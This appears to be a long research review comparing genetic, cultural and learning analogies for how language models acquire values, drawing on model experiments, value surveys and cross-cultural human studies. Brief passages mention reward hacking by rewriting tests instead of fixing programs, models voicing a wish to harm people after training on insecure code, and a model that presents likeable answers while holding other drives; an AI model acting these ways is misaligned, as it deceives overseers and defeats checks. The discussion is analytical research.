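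Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the model's biases to its training text. People had already passed on the stories that held their attention, so the text partly reflects their biases. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* takes the finding as evidence that the biases psychologists observe in the laboratory also affect culture outside it. At least one result has a simpler explanation. The product warnings were part of a report meant to help a friend who was thinking of buying the product, and a short version for that friend should keep the warning about sprained ankles.

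The experiment was also small and is now old. Most of its tests used a single text, so repeating them shows that the model treats that text consistently but gives little evidence about other texts. By comparison, *From Storytelling to Facebook* ran 120 chains of three people for each bias, and half the chains received a version of the story that differed in one detail. Most of the change in ChatGPT's stories happened in the first summary, so the later summaries added little.

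Even if models share people's content biases, those biases explain only part of what survives. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* tested every content bias supported in the literature, and found that the biases and the other measured factors together explained about a tenth of the variation in what people recalled. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* adds that counting surviving details misses what retellers invent. Its raters found that a story's emotions stayed stable through retellings, possibly because new material made up for what was lost.

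In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) ran a much longer chain, in which 50 agents each rewrote the previous agent's story. Periods of little change alternated with bursts of revision. The stories stayed similar from generation 14 to 41, which may indicate an attractor. The word "magic" lasted through almost the whole chain, while "learn" soon disappeared. These results come from a single chain, but the team also ran five simulations for each of several networks of ten agents. Stories became alike fastest when every agent read every other agent's work, and more slowly when agents formed two cliques or a circle. Denser networks also reduce diversity in theoretical models and in experiments with people.

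### Conventions and cooperation among models

Agents can also influence one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent could see its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a group.

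The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every group settled on one letter, and all but those built on the oldest Llama model did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. No engineer chose the convention, and the agents were not trying to get the whole group to agree.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when the model showed no significant preference on the first move. The preference came from how agents responded to their memories. In a game with only two letters, M and Q, agents that had failed twice with the letters in a certain order chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. After the same history with M and Q swapped, they chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Testing one copy of a model for bias would miss this tendency. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a similar effect in people, whose weak individual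 biases strongly influence the categories that large groups invent.

A settled convention lasted until the researchers added enough agents that always used the other letter, and then the whole group switched. It took more of these agents to overturn a letter that the model tended to favour. In an experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent of the group.

Unlike a naming game, the game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, gave agents a reason to cheat. Twelve agents each began with 10 units of a resource. In each round, agents met in pairs, and one could give some of its resource to the other, which received twice that amount. Everyone would gain if all gave generously, but each agent would do better by keeping its own resource. No pair met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Donors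 could see how the recipient and the recipient's earlier partners had recently behaved. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each model.

Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little on average with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. One GPT-4o agent in the first generation planned to start by giving 20 per cent of its resources, while one in the tenth planned to start with 6 per cent. The corresponding figures for Claude agents were 40 and 62 per cent. In a variant that let donors spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's, groups of Claude agents did better, but groups of Gemini agents did worse because they punished in 14 per cent of encounters.

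Both selection and attraction may have contributed. The more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of Claude's best run and in two generations of GPT-4o's best run. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents less so. Such a change in a favoured direction during transmission is attraction. Vallinder and Hughes call this evidence anecdotal and suggest testing new agents against a fixed group.

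The starting point mattered too. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave between 50 and 54 per cent on average, and in the two failures it gave 44 and 47 per cent. A chain whose eventual outcome did not depend on its starting point would not behave like this, but Griffiths and Kalish's theorem excludes chains with a *sink*, a state that learners never leave once they reach it, and a group in which nobody gives may be close to one. All three models are now old, each group contained copies of only one model, and the results come from a single game.

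### When output becomes training text

In all of these experiments with models, the parameters stayed fixed, so whatever the agents learned was in their prompts and would last only if later models trained on that text. How much such training changes a culture depends on how the models write and how much human text remains.

Suppose 60 per cent of human writers express view A and 40 per cent express view B. Suppose also that each model learns the proportions in its training text exactly and then writes at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds of one answer against another. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions and are not a published finding.

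| What each new model learns from | A's share after 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its predecessor's output | 69% | 84% | 96% | 99.8% | 100% |
| The human text plus all earlier output, in equal amounts per generation | 65% | 69% | 72% | 75% | Still rising |
| 30% original human text, 70% predecessor's output | 66% | 74% | 80% | 84% | About 86% |
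| 70% original human text, 30% predecessor's output | 63% | 64% | 65% | 65% | About 65.5% |

With no human text, view B nearly disappears within four generations. If 70 per cent of the text still comes from the original human mix, B settles at about 34.5 per cent. Keeping all the human text while adding ever more model output slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because the human share keeps shrinking. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would remove the effect on average, but post-training can sharpen a model's answers much as a temperature below 1 does.

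Researchers call the loss of variety and quality in models trained on their own output *model collapse*. Guo and colleagues studied it as a case of iterated learning, using two models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned a model on 50,000 passages of ordinary text, had it write 50,000 new passages, and trained the next generation on those. Each of the ten generations started from the same pretrained model, so changes could pass from one to the next only through the text. The models generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words at each position.

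Rare forms disappeared first. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 per cent of its original diversity after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. In English, irregular verb forms became 43 per cent less frequent. The models were writing "wringed" for "wrung" by the third generation, but still mostly used "went" in the tenth. The pattern closely matched published data on how people regularise language.

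Some loss of this kind would happen even at a temperature of 1. If a form occurs once in 100,000 passages, there is about a 61 per cent chance that a sample of 50,000 will not include it, and the next model then cannot learn it.

Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70 per cent of each generation's passages made little difference. When a larger model kept the 70 per cent that were most useful for answering questions, checking consistency and writing summaries, the score was still 0.48 at the end. This resembles an earlier finding that chains of people keep a structured language if they have to communicate with it, but let it degenerate if they only have to learn it.

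Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. They treat the initial rise as a distinctive prediction of iterated learning, but the score rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 when they started from artificially regular text. They also treat a fall in the *Zipf exponent* as a sign of narrowing, but a lower exponent normally means that word frequencies are more even. The exponent measures how steeply those frequencies drop from the most common word to the rarest.

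Their experiment corresponds to the first row of the table, since they added no human text after the start. Other researchers have studied mixtures of human and model-written text, and their results seem to conflict. According to Guo and colleagues, Gerstgrasser's team found that adding model-written text to the existing data, without replacing any, protects against collapse, while Dohmatob's team found that even a small fraction of model-written text causes strong collapse. Part of the disagreement may come from differing definitions of model collapse, since Schaeffer's team counted eight.

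Nobody outside the companies can say which row is closest to current practice. Developers of the largest models rarely publish the contents of their training text, and software for recognising model-written text makes mistakes. Even a good estimate of how much text on new web pages is model-written would not be enough, because training text also includes decades of older pages and books, and engineers filter what they collect. They also add model-written documents on purpose, as Tice and colleagues did with their documents about well-behaved AI. Filters can help if they select for usefulness, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment. But a filter that relies on a model's judgement may favour model-written text, which Laurito and colleagues found that models tend to prefer.

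None of these training experiments measured norms. If norms behave like verbs, the rule against lying should last, as "went" did, because it appears everywhere, while an exception that only a small community recognises should be lost, as "wrung" was. In the same calculation, a custom that 1 per cent of writers describe would fall to about 0.01 per cent after one generation trained only on model output. If 70 per cent of the training text were human-written, it would never fall below 0.7 per cent.

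## How well each analogy predicts the values of models

Researchers have tracked verbs across generations of models, but they have mostly measured values in single models, using survey questions and moral dilemmas. These measurements can test the analogies only if we decide beforehand what each analogy predicts, because a flexible analogy will seem to fit almost any result.

### What each analogy predicts

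The genetic analogy has two versions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which nobody steered. Some of their critics think selective breeding is a closer match, because developers choose the training text and design the rewards. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, which have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces. The breeds that attack people unprompted are mostly those bred for aggression. In this version, whether breeders got the animals they wanted, as they largely did with dogs, matters more than the fact that humans use contraception.

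Breeding for one trait can also change others, as the Lande equation describes. Suppose that two traits each have a heritable variance of 1 and that their heritable covariance is 0.5. If breeders select for the first trait with strength 1 and ignore the second, the first changes by 1 and the second by 0.5, because animals with more of one tend to have more of the other. Similarly, a developer who rewards politeness might also make a model more likely to flatter users.

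| Analogy | Where a model's values come from | What measurements should show |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Drives that happened to serve the training signal | Odd preferences that a reader of the training text could not have guessed |
| Selective breeding | Traits that developers selected, and others that vary with them | Values close to the developers' aims, with some side effects |
| Individual learning | The model's own history of rewards | Few settled values before any reward, and later ones that depend on the order of training |
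| Culture | What the writers of the training text said and did | Answers like those of the people who wrote most of the text, which vary with language, favour common and well-regarded views, and appear before any reward |

Some of these predictions overlap. The analogies with culture and selective breeding both predict an assistant that condemns slavery, for example, so the useful measurements are those for which the analogies predict different results. Surveys also record only what a model says, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a good actress to give likeable answers. A survey can therefore support the cultural analogy without doing much to refute their comparison of a model to an actress.

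### Whose answers models resemble

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family, politics and trust. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) put its questions to OpenAI's GPT 1,000 times each and compared the answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those from nations such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. They were less similar to answers from nations culturally farther from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 between similarity and cultural distance across the 49 nations for which that distance was available.

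The cultural analogy predicts GPT's resemblance to Western countries if people there wrote most of its training text. In that case, GPT should also be more like nations where more people are online, and it was, with a correlation of 0.69. But its similarity followed income per head and a United Nations index of human development more closely, at 0.85 for both. The three measures tend to rise together, so the comparison cannot show which matters. On two further statistical dimensions of the survey, GPT's answers differed from those of all the nations. This fits the natural-selection analogy better, although post-training, which no nation has gone through, could also explain it.

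Atari and colleagues also asked GPT which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, belong together. People in Western countries more often pair hair with beard, because both are kinds of hair, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is for washing hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Developers probably didn't select for this habit or reward it, so it is better evidence for the cultural analogy than an opinion on divorce.

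A questionnaire's purpose is obvious, so a model might give the answers that look best. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used ten personal dilemmas instead. In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families want her to give up her career. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised users from ten countries, and two other language models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than each country's answers to related World Values Survey questions. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

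The size of these gaps depends on how Jeripity Venkata converted the survey to the same five-point scale. A country's benchmark is meant to reach 5 only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. Japan's benchmark is exactly 5 on both divorce and religion, so the scale more likely runs from the lowest national average to the highest. This matters most for Japan, the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes that reversal to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training text. But Japan's benchmark was 5 on four of the ten dilemmas, and no reply can score above 5, so the gap on those four could not be positive. This lowered Japan's average gap, though it may not explain the whole reversal. The gap was still −0.48 when Jeripity Venkata left out the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, two of which had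 a benchmark of 5.

Nigeria had the widest gap, at 1.85, but a third of its prompts were in English and did not mention Nigeria, so nothing in those prompts indicated where the user lived. Without them the gap is still about 1.7. Jeripity Venkata reports India's gap as the second widest, at 0.82, but the published scores imply gaps of about 1.2 for both Russia and China. The two models that did the scoring may also share the bias being measured.

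The replies can be compared with one another without any benchmark. Advice averaged 3.0 for Indian users and between 3.65 and 4.23 for users from the other nine countries. The models therefore gave mildly individualist advice nearly everywhere, although the countries' benchmarks ranged from 2.1 to 4.1.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports a similar compression. When models predicted how appropriate people in a given society would find a behaviour, their predictions varied less between societies than people's own answers did. This task tests knowledge of norms, so some of the compression must be in what models know about cultures as well as in the advice they give.

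Two patterns in the dilemmas are hard to explain by selective breeding. GPT-5.4 and Claude leaned towards individualism by almost the same amount, although rival companies with different aims trained them. The lean also varied by topic. Models were far more individualist than the survey respondents on a wife's career (by 1.85 points) and arranged marriage (1.78), but slightly less so when a user wanted to challenge a manager (−0.26). Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned workplace caution from management forums and human-resources guides. A developer who wanted an assistant to encourage independence would have no obvious reason to make an exception for the office, but ten dilemmas are too few to be sure that the exception is real.

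### Whether the language of the question matters

Language is one of the easiest ways for a network to tell kinds of writer apart, so if pretraining works like cultural transmission, a question in Hindi should get an answer closer to what Hindi writers think. Researchers often rely on a link like this. For example, *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) treats a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane.

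Jeripity Venkata separated language from nationality by adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to some prompts and not to others. When the prompt named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no statistically significant difference. Cultural transmission predicts a shift towards local opinion, but on this evidence the shift is small and its direction varies between models. Naming the country made somewhat more difference, lowering the average score by 0.2 points when the prompts were already in the local language.

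The study of everyday norms supports the same conclusion. When its researchers repeated the task with prompts in the local languages of 16 societies, every model still predicted less variation between societies than the survey had found.

The Indonesian word *malu* is usually translated as "shame", but it also covers an awareness of one's place among other people, such as the feeling of having spoken out of turn in front of elders. An anthropologist who studies Indonesia reports in The Jakarta Post that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mentioned this social meaning when asked to define the word. When a question merely used the word, they treated *malu* as a private emotion to overcome by building confidence. The essay gives no counts, but its examples suggest that the models had learned the Indonesian meaning and did not apply it.

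This is probably because a network pools what it learns across languages. According to the same essay, about 90 per cent of the text used to train Meta's Llama 2 was in English, and Arabic makes up less than 1 per cent of large training collections. A network that learns how to advise an unhappy spouse mostly from English text can give that advice in fluent Indonesian. The cultural analogy is a poor guide here because people rarely learn a language separately from the norms of those who speak it.

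Differences in the bulk of the training text may affect a model's values more than the language of a question does. The anthropologist notes that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, when asked about a disagreement at work, tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing, while Western models recommend raising it privately. This fits the cultural analogy, but it also fits the selective breeding analogy, because Chinese companies chose the examples and rewards used in post-training.

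### Before and after post-training

If models get their values from a culture's text, a base model should already lean towards some of those values, but it should not if the values come from rewards. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) tested four base models and five adapted with human feedback, all from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. It measured how closely each model's spread of answers to American opinion polls matched the public's, with groups of Americans for comparison. But the companies had not published their training text, so the study could not link a model's opinions to those of the writers it had learned from.

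Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the political stances open models expressed with those in their training text. They sampled the training collections, picked out the politically engaged texts and classified their stances. All the collections leaned left. The stances in a model's training text correlated strongly with those the model expressed, and the correlation was already present in most base models and persisted after post-training. The correlation could have another cause, but Tice and colleagues found that controlled changes to the training text shifted models' choices about AI behaviour.

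Pretraining also influences the rewards themselves. A *reward model* scores answers in place of human raters during reinforcement learning. Developers usually build one from an existing language model and train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preferences, and the top answers were versions of "freedom" for the Llama model and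 of "love" for the Gemma model.

The same difference appeared in the pretrained models, before any post-training. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models in identical ways on up to 106,000 pairs of answers. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed as they added pairs, and most of it was gone after roughly 100,000. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that point. Another team's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

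Pretraining therefore affects an assistant twice, through the probabilities that the base model gives to answers and through the scores that the reward model gives them. Suppose a base model gives "freedom" twice the probability of "love", and a reward model built from it scores "freedom" one point higher. With a penalty weight of 1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds by e, which raises them from 2 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1. Meta and Google have not published the training text, so we can't say whose preference for freedom or friendship the models picked up. But random starting parameters are unlikely to explain the difference between "freedom" and "love", because it appeared in all 21 pairings of post-trained Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

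Post-training can still change a model's opinions quickly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked four base models through post-training with 550 questions on 11 topics, using GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The study did not try to separate the effects of pretraining. Most of the change came from fine-tuning on example conversations. On immigration, a small Llama model became 38 points more likely to give a neutral answer after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model, and reached that level within the first tenth of training. When trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, the same model became 15 points more likely to give a supportive answer.

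The models followed the opinions in these collections, where 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both collections were meant mainly to make models better at following instructions, so nobody had selected these opinions. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same prediction loss as pretraining, with no reward, and here too the models took on views that happened to come with the text.

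Training on preferences, which is closer to learning from reward, changed opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets differ mostly in style and tone and express much the same values. They call the changes minimal, though on climate change one method increased supportive answers by 20 points and another by 27. When they trained on pairs in which one answer supported immigration and the other opposed it, one method raised support by 53 points, while another, which penalises drifting from the starting model, hardly changed it.

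The individual-learning analogy better predicts how the order of training affects a model's values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American poll questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They fine-tuned a base model on a chosen mixture of the two groups' answers so that it leaned towards one group, then tried to remove the lean with further training. Supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the lean, however strong it was. Direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of answers, left a model close to its original lean when the mixture was balanced. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore the balance with any mixture.

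Models that ended up with the same opinions could also differ in how easily those opinions were reversed. When Liu and colleagues scaled down the parameter changes from the last stage of training, models that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers reversed 59 per cent of them, compared with 1 per cent for models that had leaned Democratic from the start. The earlier lean had survived the later training, which the models' answers alone would not reveal. Predicting this requires knowing the order in which the opinions appeared in training as well as their mixture.

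### Values that nobody wrote down

If natural selection is the right comparison, models should also have preferences that nobody intended and that the text does not explain. The best-known evidence comes from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in *Utility Engineering* (2025). As *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes it, they gave 23 models many choices between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, and fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a random variation σ²(x):

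P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If x's utility is 1 higher than y's, and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. A single set of utilities can describe all of a model's choices only if those choices are fairly consistent. According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), the main finding is that the fit improves as models get larger. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models' value systems "go beyond simply parroting training biases".

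Some of these preferences are ones no developer would want, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the consistent preferences and then tested whether they motivate behaviour. They offered models outcomes the models had ranked highly in return for better work on realistic tasks, and concluded that consistent choices are no evidence that a preference acts as an incentive or affects behaviour elsewhere. This counts against the preferences being drives in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, since human drives, such as the taste for sugar, do change what people do.

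Other researchers doubt that the preferences are so consistent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the outcomes step by step to see whether preferences changed in a sensible order. A consistent chooser who dislikes a mild injury should dislike a severe one more. The paper found current models substantially less coherent than earlier work had suggested. The models' rankings of nationalities might also come from the training text after all, because newspapers give deaths in some countries far more space than deaths in others. Comparing the rankings with newspaper coverage would help settle this.

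The most awkward result for the cultural analogy comes from Liu and colleagues. They took Llama models that leaned towards one group or the other and had these "teachers" answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, which covered pronoun puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller "student" models on the answers, which contained no explicit opinions. Liu and colleagues grouped the results separately by test, by the teacher's training method, by student model and by subject (party politics, education or religion). In every group, the students had on the whole taken on some of their teachers' lean. This fits the cultural analogy poorly, because a child could not learn her teacher's religion from a page of sums. The answers carried the lean, but probably in a form that no human reader would recognise as an opinion. Because models wrote the answers, the result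 doesn't show that human writing passes on values in this way.

Reward hacking fits the individual-learning analogy best. It means earning a high score in a way developers did not intend, for example by rewriting the tests that check a program instead of fixing the program. Human writing mostly disapproves of cheating, so we would not expect text alone to make an assistant cheat. OpenAI's documents about good and bad AI also made no significant difference on the tests that gave models a chance to cheat. However, a model that has learned to cheat from rewards may well be using tricks it first picked up from people's accounts of cheating.

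### Whether copying the text explains everything

Most of the evidence for the cultural analogy can be explained more simply by models reproducing their training data. Suppose that Western writers produce 90 per cent of the text about family duty, and 70 per cent of them favour following one's own wishes. Other writers produce the remaining 10 per cent, and 30 per cent of them favour the same. A model that matched the text would favour individual choice 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent of the time, and the second group would find it Western. One could predict this from the proportions alone, without Boyd and Richerson's theory of cultural transmission.

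The objection is right about cultural evolution theory, but it doesn't help the rival analogies, which did not lead us to expect that a model would pair hair with beard as a Dutch person does. Reproducing the data is unbiased transmission, so the result supports the cultural analogy's simplest claim. The more distinctive parts of the theory would gain support only if models departed from the proportions in the text in the ways the theory describes.

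One such departure is conformity. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that advanced models' survey answers gather around an idealised core, but raters who agree with one another could also have caused that. The mixtures that Liu and colleagues used are a better test, because the researchers knew the proportions. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which a model sides with each group, its agreement with the first group is:

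A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

If a share p of the training answers came from the first group, an unbiased copier would have A = p, while a conformist would have A above p when p is more than one half and below p when it is less. All the models were conformist on questions that the training text had covered in different wording. An unbiased copier would also look conformist if only its most likely answer were counted, because that would always be the majority answer. But the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, when they mixed in unrelated training tasks, and when they started from assistants instead of base models.

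The prediction loss is lowest when a model matches the proportions exactly, so a short run of fine-tuning may stop well before that point. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement stayed close to the mixture, which suggests that conformity depends on how a model answers as well as on what it has learned. On questions the text had not covered, the models moved less towards the majority, and the movement levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70 per cent of the answers. These results come from post-training on at most a few hundred poll questions, repeated in many wordings, and may not carry over to pretraining, where the text is far more varied.

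The theory would also gain support if models gave some sources more weight than their share of the text. Developers' filters and the experiments with tagged sources make this plausible, but the surveys cannot separate a view's prestige from its volume, because the groups with the most respected outlets also write much of the text. The studies of change along chains, in which models are trained on their predecessors' output, have tracked grammar and vocabulary but not values.

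On current evidence, the analogy with culture best predicts a model's opinions, while the analogy with individual learning better predicts how training stages interact and the behaviour that rewards encouraged.

| Prediction | Analogy it comes from | Evidence so far | Direct test that varied the pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers resemble those of the writers | Culture | Strong | Only for text about AI |
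| Values appear before any reward | Culture | Good, in several families of base model | Only for text about AI |
| Answers follow the language of the question | Culture | Weak, and models differ in direction | None known |
| Common views gain more than their share | Cultural evolution theory | Found in fine-tuning | None known |
| Well-regarded sources count for more | Cultural evolution theory | Indirect | None known for opinions |
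| Values drift along chains of models | Cultural evolution theory | Found for language, not for values | None known for values |
| The order of training matters | Individual learning | Good, within post-training | One, in which adding documents late worked nearly as well |
| Values match developers' aims, with side effects | Selective breeding | Mixed | Only for text about AI |
| Drives appear that the text could not predict | Natural selection | Disputed | None known |

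Selective breeding gets a mixed score. Developers clearly get much of what they select for, such as politeness, but they did not select the Western habits that came with it. The analogy predicts that some other traits will change along with the chosen one, which fits the models that began to express a wish to harm people after training on insecure code. Only the cultural analogy offers a way to predict which traits will change, because traits that go together in people's writing about malicious characters should also go together in the model. Natural selection is the hardest analogy to score because Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with what a much more capable system would do once it could act on its own preferences, which no survey of current models measures.

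A direct test of the theory's distinctive claims would require training base models from scratch on text in which the share of each opinion is known. Researchers could invent a dispute, such as whether a fictional town should let strangers draw water from its well, and add documents to ordinary web text in which 60 per cent of the townspeople say yes. An unbiased copier sampled at a temperature of 1 would say yes 60 per cent of the time, and a conformist would say it more often. In the training text for a second model, the 40 per cent who say no could include the writers whom other documents quote with admiration, with the number of documents on each side unchanged. If the second model said yes less often than the first, prestige would have had an effect beyond that of the number of documents. Tice and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, so a laboratory with a comparable budget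 could run this experiment.

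## Whether cultural inheritance is a reason for optimism about AI

If a model gets most of its opinions from the people who wrote its training text, it may also get much of their decency. That would be good news for anyone who fears the odd, unchosen drives that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. The optimistic argument has four steps:

1. People learn much of their decency from the culture around them.
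2. Pretraining passes that culture on to a model.
3. Later training does not destroy what the model received.
4. Models therefore start nearer to human values than the genetic analogy suggests.

### Generosity in fifteen societies

If people's decency came entirely from their genes, we would expect them to treat strangers about equally well everywhere. University students from Pittsburgh to Tokyo behave much alike in experiments, but they are a narrow sample. So Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the same experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers.

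They relied mainly on the *ultimatum game*, which 564 pairs of people played for at least a day's wages. The first player offers part of the money to the second, and neither knows who the other is. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares, but if she refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer as little as possible.

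In none of the societies did first players commonly do that. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in industrialised countries. The anthropologists also ranked each society by how much its members gain from working together and by how much they trade in markets:

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Gains from cooperation | Market trade |
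|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | Not comparable | 7 | 9 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 6 | 5 |
| Shona, Zimbabwe | 44% | 9 of 118 | 1 | 10 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 | 2 | 9.25 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 | 4.5 |

(In Lamalera, the second players responded to offers that the experimenter had made up.) Societies with higher scores tended to make higher offers, and the two scores explained a substantial part of the differences between societies. The players' own circumstances, such as age, sex and wealth, did not consistently explain how they played.

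A player may make a generous offer out of fairness or out of fear that a lower one would be refused. The Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20 per cent or less, but only 4 of the 34 larger ones. At those rates, a Hadza player would keep an average of about 46 per cent of the money by offering 20 per cent, and about 62 per cent by offering 30 per cent. So a selfish player would have avoided the lowest offers. But in every society where anyone refused, the average offer was higher than the one that would have earned the most, although cautious players might also have offered extra to be safe.

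Some results make sense only in light of local custom. The Au and their neighbours, the Gnau, refused offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

The games don't prove that people learned their generosity from one another, because people in the same place face the same conditions and each might have discovered independently that cooperation is beneficial. But generosity doesn't benefit the giver in a single anonymous game, so the players probably brought their habits from daily life. In the six-society study, children also moved towards local adults' behaviour when giving required a sacrifice. Many researchers go further. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* (2017) reports that those who believe people make sacrifices to reward cooperation and punish cheating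 also think cultural evolution played a key role in making people cooperative.

This evidence partly supports the optimistic argument. Culture seems to affect how generous people are, but every society showed some generosity, and the generosity common to all of them could come from genes.

### What twin studies leave out

Twin and adoption studies seem to count against the argument's first step. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest method estimates the influence of genes (h²) and of the shared home (c²) as:

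h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

c² = 2r₂ − r₁

If the correlation is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, for example, genes account for 40 per cent of the variation between people and the shared home for 10 per cent. The rest comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error. Studies of personality and behaviour generally find that genes account for a large share and the home for a small one. If parents make so little difference, it may seem strange to credit culture with much of human decency.

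But these studies explain why people in one society differ from one another. A norm that everybody there has learned makes no difference between them, so it counts for nothing in the results. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that the share attributed to genes, called *heritability*, therefore depends on how much culture varies among the people studied. If V_G, V_C and V_E are the amounts of variation due to genes, to culture and to everything else, then:

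h² = V_G / (V_G + V_C + V_E)

Suppose that average offers are 26 per cent in one society and 44 per cent in another, as among the Machiguenga and the Orma. Suppose that everyone within a society has learned the same norm, that V_G and V_E are both 25, and that the two societies do not differ genetically in generosity. Heritability is then 50 per cent within each society. If we pool equal numbers from both, the difference in norms adds a V_C of 81, and heritability falls to 19 per cent. Culture explains 62 per cent of the variation in the pooled sample, although a twin study in either society would have found no effect of culture.

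In a real example, Samuelsson and colleagues estimated the heritability of reading and spelling scores at 0.84 among Australian twins in kindergarten, but at only 0.33 among Swedish and Norwegian twins of that age. Australian kindergartens taught all children to read. In Scandinavia, how much children learned at home depended on their parents. A year later, once Scandinavian schools had begun teaching reading and the children's lessons had become more alike, the estimate there was 0.79, though the children's genes had not changed.

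Uchiyama and colleagues add that 94 per cent of the twin pairs in a review of studies from 1958 to 2012 came from Western populations. Twin researchers have therefore rarely studied the range of cultures that the ultimatum games covered.

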